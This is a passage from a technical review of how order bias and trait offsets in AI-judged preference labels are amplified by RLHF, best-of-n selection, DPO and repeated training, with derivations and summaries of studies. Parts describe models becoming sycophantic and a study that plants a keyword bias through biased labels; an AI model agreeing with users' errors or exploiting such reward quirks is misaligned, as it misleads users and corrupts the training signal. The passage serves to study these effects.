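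For training, the cause of a preference matters less than whether the reward is deserved, and deciding that requires a standard from outside the judge. On one adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark with human verdicts, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while humans preferred it 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues used the human verdicts to fit a correction for length and format, which raised agreement from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, however, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and a correction that treated length as a bias reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

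Xu and colleagues therefore propose using a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to correct for a trait. They ran 6,000 trials for each number of labels, and with ten or more, their test never turned on the correction when length was a legitimate sign of quality. When the correction would have helped, the test turned it on only 59% of the time with 40 trusted labels.

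## How policy training enlarges a small reward error

With a trait offset δ of 0.10, formatted answers beat equally good plain ones in the labels only 52.5% of the time, instead of 50%. But training a policy to maximise the resulting reward could raise the share of answers it formats from 50% to 73%, or to 88% if developers halve the KL penalty β.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

To see why the best policy weights each response by exp(r/β), define, for a given prompt,

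π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r(y) gives β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this in place of the reward, the training objective for any policy π becomes

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

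Now add δ to the reward of every response with some trait. Each of these responses gets exp(δ/β) times its previous weight, and the others keep theirs. Therefore

odds of the trait with the offset = exp(δ/β) × odds without it

The odds on the right side of the formula are those of a policy trained on the same rewards without the offset. They equal the reference model's odds only if the rest of the reward favours neither group of responses. The table shows the formula's results under that assumption.

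| δ | β | Factor for the odds | From 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

With a β of 1, a trait that starts in 50% of responses ends up in a share equal to its win rate in the labels. Any smaller β enlarges the error. A rare trait's odds grow by the same factor, but it can still be absent from most responses, as when it becomes seven times as common and reaches 6.9%.

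The penalty only weakly limits a trait that is already common. A policy that formats every answer can be as little as log 2, or 0.69, away from one that formats half of them. With a β of 0.1, the penalty for that distance is only 0.07. Going from formatting 1% of answers to formatting all of them requires a distance of at least log 100, or 4.6, so the penalty is at least 0.46.

In the formula, δ is in log-odds. Developers who rescale the rewards before training also rescale δ, so they can't judge the risk from β alone.

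The two effects of order can also reinforce each other. With a κ of 1.36 and a trait that comes first in 55% of mixed pairs, the offset is 0.12, and training with a β of 0.1 moves the trait from 50% to 77%. The position shift also shrinks small quality gaps to about 65% of their proper size. If developers make up for this by lowering β to 0.065, the trait reaches 86%.

### Training may stop before the optimum

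A real training run has a limited number of steps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for what happens along the way. The company trained Beam, an open-weight model, with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In this method the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If a share s of responses shows some behaviour, its log-odds L change at the rate

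dL/dt ≈ 2c · g · s(1 − s)

Here c is a learning constant, and g is the behaviour's reward advantage in standard deviations of the rewards within a group.

At the optimum, an offset raises the log-odds of common and rare traits equally. Before that, under this equation, a trait at 50% gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one at 1% for the same g. A short run could therefore make a common formatting habit dominant and leave a rare one almost unchanged.

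The offset also matters more when the responses otherwise earn similar rewards. An offset of 0.10 gives a g of 0.1 if rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.2.

Reflection AI fitted the learning constant on one run and used a related equation to predict how much each reward component would rise in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. Measurements from before reinforcement learning were enough to predict whether a given reward function would strengthen or suppress unwanted behaviours. The company used such predictions to counter heavy use of templates and unnecessary markdown. So formatting habits can grow during training in practice, although Reflection AI's report doesn't trace them to the order of responses.

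### When the trait makes responses worse

Suppose formatting lowers an answer's real quality by c, also measured in log-odds. The net reward for formatting is then δ − c, so training multiplies the odds of formatting by exp((δ − c)/β).

If the offset δ is 0.10, β is 0.1 and formatting lowers an answer's true reward by 0.05, training raises the share of formatted answers from 50% to 62%. Without the offset, the share would fall to 38%. If formatting lowers the true reward by 0.30, the share falls either way, to 12% with the offset and 5% without it. An offset can therefore help a harmful trait persist even when training makes it less common.

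A trait becomes more common only if it lowers quality by less than its offset. For a δ of 0.10, this means an unbiased judge would choose the plain version less than 52.5% of the time. Typically, the style changes a lot while each response loses a little quality. The losses add up if many traits have offsets, and this calculation leaves out any harm the judge doesn't notice.

### Choosing the best of n responses

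Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the reference model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an example with two equally likely responses, one of which has a higher reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it returns the higher-reward response unless all n draws produce the other one, which gives a probability of 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If a share p of responses have some trait, and those responses always score higher than the rest, the same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 draws, a trait at 50% rises to more than 99.9%, and a trait at 1% rises to 15%.

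This result doesn't depend on the size of the reward gap. If the responses are otherwise equal, an offset of 0.001 has the same effect as an offset of 1.

Differences in quality between responses weaken the effect. Suppose the rest of the reward follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation s, for responses with and without the trait. For a small offset δ, the odds of the trait are then multiplied by roughly exp(δ · m/s), where m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 draws, m is 1.77, so an offset of 0.10 raises the trait's frequency from 50% to 54% if s is 1, and to about 71% if s is 0.2.

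Comparing this factor with exp(δ/β) shows that best-of-n selection acts like a KL penalty with β = s/m. With 16 draws and s = 1, β is about 0.57, so selection enlarges the offset far less than training with β = 0.1 would. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 draws. Earlier papers had treated this upper bound as the exact value.

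### Direct preference optimisation

The same factor appears in direct preference optimisation. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, set out the link between reward and policy that the method relies on:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term that is the same for every response to the prompt

Training fits the difference between two such rewards to the log-odds in the labels. If the labels favor a formatted answer over an equally good plain one by log-odds of δ, the policy fits them by multiplying the formatted answer's odds against the plain one by exp(δ/β).

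Hard labels can have a stronger effect. If a judge at temperature zero favours the first response and the formatted answer always comes first, the formatted answer wins every close pair. A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no finite difference in reward fits it exactly. Xia and colleagues warn that when preferences are nearly deterministic, direct preference optimisation can overfit the labels regardless of the KL penalty.

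### When training makes models agree with users

Some of the most direct evidence that optimisation enlarges a reward error concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens this or any other behaviour. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then, at the optimum,

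share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the reference model's responses. It is positive when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among responses with the behaviour than among the others. If β is large, the sign usually depends on which group has the higher average reward, but if β is small, the few responses with the highest rewards can determine the sign.

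For example, suppose that half of all answers are formatted and each has a reward of 1. Nine in ten plain answers have a reward of 0, and the tenth has a reward of 3. Formatted answers have the higher average reward, and training with a β of 2 raises their share to 55%. Stronger optimisation, with a β of 0.5, lowers their share to 15% because the policy shifts towards the plain answers with a reward of 3. Stronger optimisation can therefore reverse an effect as well as enlarge it. Adding a constant offset δ to the reward of every formatted answer still multiplies their odds by exp(δ/β), but they may become less common than they were before training.

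Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins such a comparison. Agreeing responses can therefore win most of these comparisons without earning a higher average reward, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

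The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this rate was similar for reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

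They then applied best-of-n selection to responses from a different model. A larger n made the selected response more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the other prompts. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The reward gap may not come entirely from agreement. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, and acknowledge that a reward model may have scored the more encouraging or assertive style higher. They also started from existing reward models, so the experiment connects a reward gap to behaviour but doesn't show how biased labels created the gap.

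Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each agreeing response when the user is wrong. They proved that the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = max{0, β log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses under the reference model. The resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would produce. Shapira and colleagues did not test the formula, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection.

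If the groups differ only by a constant offset, λ equals δ, so the penalty removes the error exactly. The penalty suits agreement with false beliefs, which is never a sign of accuracy. It is less suitable for traits such as formatting, which sometimes makes an answer better, because keeping formatting at its original level would remove the deserved part of its reward along with the undeserved part.

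### A model of stressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same mathematics to human raters. They suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional support. If a fifth of labels come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing such a response by 15 percentage points, the average win rate of these responses rises from 50% to 53%.

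That adds 0.12 to the difference in reward. The paper derives that adding δ to this difference multiplies the policy's odds by exp(δ/β). With a β of 0.1, supportive responses would rise from 50% to 77%.

The paper also covers raters who share an employer and working conditions. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average harder to estimate but doesn't change the three-point shift.

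The paper contains no measurements of stressed raters, and its figures are illustrative, but it offers a plan for testing the idea. Order effects are easier to test than stress effects because a developer can swap two responses but can't easily have the same rater judge a pair once while stressed and once while calm.

### A trait that accompanies quality

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, followed a biased trait from the labels to the policy. They first trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce both good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that didn't when a prompt contained "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

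Only the winner contained the keyword in 41% of these pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its labels scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of similar pairs.

Training the policy on this reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%. Direct preference optimisation gave the same result. Best-of-16 selection raised the share from 20% to 60%.

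In another version, the model associated the keyword with quality on all prompts, not just those containing "can you". The table compares the results with 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the share expected if every answer with the keyword outscored every answer without it.

| Responses to choose from | Measured share with the keyword | Share from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
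| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The measured shares are slightly lower, presumably because some answers without the keyword were good enough to win. When the researchers made the link between keyword and quality weak, best-of-16 selection still tripled the share, from 11% to 33%. When they made answers with and without the keyword about equally good, the share didn't rise.

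Much of this growth could have happened without a biased reward model. Four independent reward models that gave lower scores to answers with the keyword in similar pairs still selected more answers containing it, because this policy's answers with "AI" were better. The main results therefore combine the reward for better answers with the bias toward the keyword itself.

A further experiment separates the two more clearly. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the biased labels and used them to train two ordinary models in which the keyword had no link to quality. In Qwen3-4B, the keyword's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4%, a gain of 0.90 in log-odds. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 11.0% to 15.0%, a gain of 0.36. Both results are for the point in training with the best win rate. For comparison, the researchers applied best-of-n selection with an independent reward model, and the keyword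 became slightly less common. This is a weaker control than a second PPO run on unbiased labels, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the labels.

A different test mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data. When these pairs made up 5% of the data, best-of-n selection increased use of the keyword about as much as it did with the original biased dataset. A small part of the data can therefore create an offset if nothing in the rest contradicts it.

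### No direct test of order-biased labels

These experiments show that optimisation can enlarge a preference for agreement or for a keyword, but they don't involve the order of responses. The formula applies to a trait offset whatever its origin, so an offset from unbalanced order should grow in the same way. However, a literature search found no study that compared a policy trained on order-biased labels with one trained on balanced labels.

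The closest comparison found is by Xia and colleagues, who list position bias among their reasons for distrusting AI labels. They randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a preference dataset, restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs, and trained a policy on the mixture with direct preference optimisation. They trained another policy on the original labels. The table shows each policy's win rate against the starting model on film reviews and against reference responses on the other tasks.

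| Task | Starting model | Mixed labels | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 68.0% |

The summary and dialogue results used a sampling temperature of 0.1. Policies trained on mixed labels still improved, but they made only about half the gain of policies trained on the original labels on summaries and dialogue, and roughly three-quarters of it on film reviews. These gains are measured from 50%, the result expected in an even contest with the starting model. The test provides little evidence about trait offsets because the label reversals were random. They weakened the signal without favouring any trait, much as a position shift does when the order is random.

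Xia and colleagues also tried labels from a weak AI judge, Qwen3-1.7B, which agreed with a stronger model on 62% of pairs. A policy trained on a mixture of the two models' labels won 72% of its comparisons, and one trained only on the stronger model's labels won 84%. The order of the responses may have caused some of the weak judge's errors, but the researchers didn't separate these from its other errors.

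Several methods for training policies with pairwise judges are designed to remove order effects. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) trains its reward model on both orders of each pair and penalises inconsistent verdicts. The order tests in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* measure the accuracy of judges, not the quality of the policies trained with them. *Writing-Zero* (2025) tracked how often its judge chose the first response, and the rate moved towards 50% during the judge's own training. These measurements show whether a judge has become less sensitive to order, but not how different a policy would have been if the judge had stayed as sensitive as before.

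## How an order effect could pass into the next judge and the next round

Developers often train a new judge on an older judge's verdicts, and a new pairwise judge can learn the older one's position preference. Developers also often put a policy through several rounds of preference training. The policy can't learn the position preference itself, but an order effect can wrongly reward a trait such as extra formatting, which the policy can carry into the next round and gain more of there.

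### Judges that learn position

Suppose an old judge with a κ of 0.95 labels many pairs of equally good responses, so the first response wins 72% of the time. If a developer trains a new pairwise judge on these pairs in the same order, the predictions that best fit the labels also give the first response a 72% chance, and the new judge ends up with the same κ. If the developer instead reshuffles the order within each pair before training, the response that now comes first wins half the time, so the new judge has no position preference to learn. The labels are still weaker than they should be, though, and still contain any trait offset.

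A judge trained on balanced labels may still favour a position, because it starts as a language model that may already do so. *Writing-Zero* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write sample judgements for training a new judge of creative writing. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. *Writing-Zero* kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and trained the new judge on both versions of each. The first response therefore won exactly half of these examples.

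During the reinforcement learning that followed, the new judge still picked the first response more often in some batches and the second more often in others. The developers responded by giving more weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the judge picked less often in that batch. If the judge picks the first response in 60 of 100 comparisons, correct verdicts for the first response get a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second get 1.2.

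Some trained judges depend on position for most of their verdicts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested several judges with the pairs in their original order, with every pair swapped, and with random swaps. RRM-7B's score on PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, shifted by 46 points, from 75.8% in one fixed order to 29.6% in the other. With random swaps, it scored 51.0%. If the correct response stayed in the same position throughout each fixed order and all pairs had the same quality gap, the two fixed-order scores correspond to a κ of about 1.0 in size and a quality gap of only 0.14. The test doesn't show whether RRM-7B learned this position bias from its labels or already had it.

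Across six benchmarks, RRM-7B's scores varied with order by 22.1 points on average. Two versions of another judge, RM-R1-7B, varied by 4.6 and 6.2 points. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, varied by 1.3 points. Its developers shuffled the responses during training and credit this for the improvement, but they didn't compare it with a version trained without shuffling. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge with a similar design, already varied by only 2.5 points.

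A judge can also have a strong position preference and still score about the same in both orders. If the correct response comes first in half the pairs, swapping the order helps the judge on about as many pairs as it hurts. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other on the PPE Correctness benchmark, yet changed its verdict on 44.1% of the pairs.

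### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta tried to remove this inconsistency through training. They built 22,000 pairs of answers in which the better one was known, for example by pairing a good answer with an answer to an altered version of the question, or a correct maths solution with a wrong one. They then used reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason about each pair and pick the better answer.

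The researchers compared three training schemes for the 8-billion-parameter judge. One showed each pair in a single random order. Another showed both orders and rewarded each correct verdict separately. The third gave a reward only if the judge was correct in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first response would get no reward. They also trained a judge that scores one response at a time, so order can't affect its scores, but it can give two responses the same score.

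| Judge | Verdict changed, PPE Correctness | Correct in both orders | Verdict changed, JudgeBench | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
| 8B, one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| 8B, both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| 8B, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| 70B, both orders | 21.9% | 61.2% | 20.6% | 60.0% |
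| 8B, one response at a time | 9.4% (ties) | 53.8% | 8.0% (ties) | 57.7% |

On PPE Correctness, showing both orders reduced contradictions no more than showing one random order. The consistency reward reduced them by another eight percentage points but didn't improve accuracy in a single order. About five of those eight points were contradictions that became correct in both orders, and the rest became wrong in both. A developer who swaps the order to find doubtful labels would therefore no longer catch some of this judge's errors.

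A preference for one order also remained on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs. Before training, the 8B model scored 67.4% in the benchmark's first order and 42.3% with the order swapped. After training with the consistency reward, it scored 52.3% and 64.6%, so the gap halved but changed direction. The labels can't explain this, because each pair's winner was fixed in advance and didn't depend on any judge's verdict. Training on clean labels can therefore weaken a position preference, or even reverse it, without removing it.

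*ConsistRM* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by only 1.4 points. The paper suggests that on hard examples a model learns shallow links between prompts and answers. Its own method, which builds training labels from the judge's more consistent verdicts, reduced position bias much more.

Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, trained two judges to compare the visual quality of videos. On the researchers' own benchmark, swapping the order of the two videos changed 16.4% of verdicts from the judge that answers directly, 21.1% from the one that explains its reasoning first, and 29.9% from a general-purpose video judge. On another benchmark, the swap changed between 10% and 11% of verdicts from each of the three, so the new judges' advantage may be limited to the kind of comparison they were trained on.

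One stage of Han and colleagues' training taught the judge basic visual concepts, such as recognising a centred composition. It had nothing to do with order, but still reduced position bias by 6%. Better perception may have widened the quality gaps the judge detected without changing κ, which the researchers didn't estimate.

### Pairwise judges as live rewards

A pairwise judge that supplies the reward during policy training commonly compares the policy's responses to the same prompt, and the software converts the verdicts into a reward for each response, as *IRPM* (2026) describes. GRPO then subtracts the average reward for that group of responses from each reward, so only differences within the group affect training.

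Suppose the judge compares every response with the same reference, which always comes second. The position shift then adds the same κ to every response's log-odds of winning. If the reward were measured in log-odds, subtracting the average reward would remove the shift. Most systems use wins or win probabilities instead. The same κ changes a win probability less when it is near 0 or 1, so subtracting the average leaves some distortion.

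With a κ of 0.95, responses that are better than the reference by 1 and 2 have win probabilities of 0.88 and 0.95, a difference half as large as it would be without the shift. Responses that are worse by 1 and 2 have win probabilities of 0.49 and 0.26, a difference about one and a half times as large as it would be without the shift. The policy therefore learns more about avoiding poor responses than about improving good ones, but a better response still earns a higher expected reward.

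Hard verdicts at temperature zero can lose all of the signal. Any response less than 0.95 worse than the reference still wins. If the whole group wins, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

*Writing-Zero* picks the reference at random from the group and gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without subtracting an average. It argues that wins and losses should balance. They would not balance if the reference always came second. With a κ of 0.95 and one verdict per comparison, responses as good as the reference would earn +0.44 on average. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average direction of a basic policy update, but it makes individual updates noisier. Rubric-ARM avoids the problem by judging each response against the reference in both orders and averaging the two results.

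Position has a different effect when some responses are listed first more often than others. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs in a group, which means 120 comparisons for 16 responses. If software always listed the lower-numbered response first, response 1 would come first in all 15 of its comparisons and response 16 in none. If all the responses were equally good and κ were 0.95, response 1 would win 72% of its comparisons and response 16 would win 28%.

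Normally the numbering has nothing to do with content, so these undeserved rewards are noise that averages out over many prompts. But if the software numbered responses as they were completed, short ones would tend to come first, and the undeserved rewards would favor brevity at every training step.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes a method that needs fewer comparisons. The judge compares response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, and finally the last with the first. For 16 responses, this takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response comes first once and second once, so if all are equally good, the expected effect of position cancels exactly.

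The order effect doesn't cancel for every response if the responses differ in quality. Say a response faces one equal rival and one that is worse by 4, and the position advantage κ is 0.95. If it comes first only against the equal rival, it can expect 1.68 wins out of two. If it comes first only against the weaker one, it can expect 1.27, because the position advantage goes to a comparison it would almost certainly have won anyway. This difference is again noise as long as the circle is arranged at random.

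### How an offset can grow from round to round

A single round of training multiplies a trait's odds by exp(δ/β), if the policy reaches its optimum. If the next round starts from the trained policy, uses it as the new reference model and repeats the same offset, the odds grow by the same factor again. After T rounds,

odds of the trait = exp(Tδ/β) × odds without the offset

A δ of 0.02, for example, corresponds to a win rate of 50.5% in the labels. A judge with a κ of 0.20 would produce this offset if formatted answers came first in 55% of mixed pairs. With a β of 0.1, one round would multiply the odds of formatting by 1.22 and raise its share from 50% to 55%. Five rounds would multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7, and raise the share to 73%. A trait that started at 10% would reach 23% after the same five rounds.

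The growth comes from the moving reference model. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous policy, never the total distance from the original. If the reward is the same every round, five rounds with a β of 0.1 have the same optimum as one round with a β of 0.02. The effect of real quality differences grows in the same way. A quality advantage worth 1 unit of reward adds fifty times as much log-odds per round as an undeserved bonus of 0.02, so the bonus matters mainly between responses of nearly equal quality.

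The table shows how the result changes under other conditions, with five rounds, a δ of 0.02 in size and a β of 0.1.

| Condition | Factor for the odds | Share, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Same offset, reference moves each round | 2.7 | 73% |
| Same offset, reference stays at the original model | 1.2 | 55% |
| Offset alternates, starting and ending positive | 1.2 | 55% |
| Sign chosen at random each round (typical range) | 0.64 to 1.56 | 39% to 61% |
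| Same offset, trait lowers quality by 0.01 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Same offset, trait lowers quality by 0.03 | 0.61 | 38% |

These figures are derived from the model, not measured. With a fixed reference, more rounds don't move the optimum, even if each round starts from the latest policy. If the effect's sign varies randomly between rounds, the effects mostly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If a trait lowers quality and the judge detects this, the resulting pressure against the trait also compounds, so repeated training can remove a trait that one round would only have made slightly less common.

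Growth also slows as the trait becomes common, because labels can reward it only in mixed pairs, where one response has the trait and the other doesn't. If a share s of responses have the trait, a random pair is mixed with probability 2s(1 − s). That is half of all pairs when s is 50%, but only about 2% when s is 99%. At 99%, 10,000 new pairs would include about 200 mixed ones, and the sampling error of the offset would be about 0.14, seven times the offset. A reward model trained only on these new labels could easily learn an offset in the opposite direction.

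### Experiments with repeated training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when models train on their own output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave small and medium-sized models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone. Each model then generated training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength out of 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

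When each new model simply imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed amplification. Amplification in chat responses was fragile. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples but faded with 26, and the growth did not recur in ten reruns with different random seeds. The general lack of amplification is roughly what the formula predicts, since imitation contains no preference for the trait, so δ is zero.

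Preference training gave a different result. In each cycle, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to make the model favour its own latest responses over the original model's. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes reaching the top of the scale, when each cycle started from the previous cycle's checkpoint and used it as the reference model. Growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and growth there stopped after the second cycle.

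The contrast is evidence that the moving reference plays a role, but the experiment didn't test a small offset. The winning response always came from the model with the trait, which creates much stronger pressure than a 50.5% win rate. As the trait grew, the difference between winners and losers probably grew too, so the pressure may have increased from cycle to cycle.

In the imitation experiments, models with amplified traits often became incoherent, and one ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. Roe and colleagues consider continued preference training more worrying because responses stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. The preference experiments used small datasets, and the researchers measured each trait with only 12 questions.

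Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds of reinforcement learning with the model that tended to mention "AI" in its better answers. After each round, they collected four responses from the best policy to each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and added the rankings to the old labels. They then trained a new reward model and started again from the initial policy.

The keyword's share rose quickly towards 100% in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth. By then nearly every new response contained the keyword, so most new pairs had it in both responses and couldn't reward it. This is the same shortage of mixed pairs as in the calculation above. The policy's win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the keyword and quality were correlated in this model's answers.

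Every round restarted from the initial policy, so the experiment shows how accumulated labels change the reward, but not how a trait compounds when the reference policy changes between rounds. An offset caused by order may also be unrelated to quality, so removing it might reduce quality less than removing the keyword did, but no one tested this.

More ordinary training gives a hint that the effect of style can grow over several rounds. Rubric-ARM was used to train a policy with direct preference optimisation, keeping only pairs that received the same verdict in both orders. Between rounds one and three, the policy's raw score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, rose from 47.1 to 52.0, while its length-adjusted score rose only from 42.5 to 44.0. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, its raw score rose by 1.0 while its style-adjusted score fell by 0.6.

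Longer or more elaborate answers could explain much of the raw gain. A constant position shift couldn't have caused it directly, since the developers discarded contradictory verdicts. The judge may have favored longer answers, or the longer answers may have been better.

### When the policy supplies its own reward

A policy can also grade its own responses. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward is the log-probability of a response under the current policy, which is also the reference model. This reward scores each response separately, so it has no order effect of its own, but the policy may already have a trait left by an earlier round.

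Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting point shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their theorem measures a poor start by how little probability the model gives to its own favourite response, and success by how confident the model later becomes in its favourite. Neither measure depends on whether the favourite is good, so the theorem is narrower than their description of it as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. They write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

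The exact update shows the risk. Putting log π_t(y) in place of the reward gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(log π_t(y) / β) = π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

The log-odds between any two responses therefore grow by a factor of 1 + 1/β each round. With a β of 1, they double. Suppose an earlier order effect left a policy choosing a formatted answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. After five rounds of self-reward, it would choose the formatted one 99.8% of the time. The increase in log-odds gets larger each round, whereas a constant offset would add the same amount every time. This calculation assumes the simplified reward, and a policy that writes out a verdict on its own answers could behave differently.

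### When to expect compounding

An order effect should compound if each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from it, and if the offset keeps the same sign. The new labels must also still contain enough mixed pairs to reward the trait, and the offset must be larger than any harm the judge detects.

The order effect is likely to keep pushing the trait in the same direction if every round uses the same judge and prompt and the software keeps linking position to the trait, for example by always listing the newest model's response first. The direction can also persist when order is balanced, if responses with the trait gain more from being listed first than other responses do. Randomly ordering every pair in each round would remove the link between position and trait, but not this difference in gain.

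Changing the judge can reverse the offset even if the software stays the same. In Xu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the first response and DeepSeek-chat favoured the second. A developer who replaced one with the other between rounds would accidentally undo some of the trait's earlier growth. If the developer instead trained the new judge on the old one's verdicts, in their original order, the new judge could learn the position shift and its direction, and the trait would keep growing.

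## Which labelling and aggregation schemes remove the effect for pairs

Developers can reduce an order effect before training by changing how the judge compares each pair or how they combine its verdicts. The schemes differ in what they remove and how many judge calls they need. None removes a bias that stays the same when the responses swap places, such as a preference for long answers.

In one example pair, response A is slightly better than response B (Δ = 0.5) and would win 62.2% of the time without an order effect. With a judge whose κ is 1, A wins 81.8% of the time when shown first and 37.8% when shown second. The table gives A's average win rate in the labels under each scheme, calculated from the model assuming that verdicts vary independently from call to call.

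| Scheme | A's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| One call in a random order | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| Both orders, average of the probabilities | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| Both orders, average of the log-odds | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| Both orders, contradictory verdicts count as ties | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| Both orders, contradictory verdicts dropped | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Majority of five votes, all in one random order | 61.7% | 0.48 |
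| Two judges with shifts of +1 and −1, average of the log-odds | 62.2% | 0.50 |
| One call, with a fitted position term | 62.2% | 0.50 |

### Averaging the two orders

Lee and colleagues introduced the usual remedy for order effects in AI feedback. Their judge read every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and they averaged the two probabilities to get a soft label for the reward model. They had found order effects mainly in their smaller judges.

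In the example, the average is 59.8%, the same as the long-run result of a coin toss. Averaging improves on a coin toss because every pair gets the averaged label, whereas a single call would give A a soft label of either 82% or 38%. But the average is too close to 50%, because averaging probabilities shrinks quality gaps.

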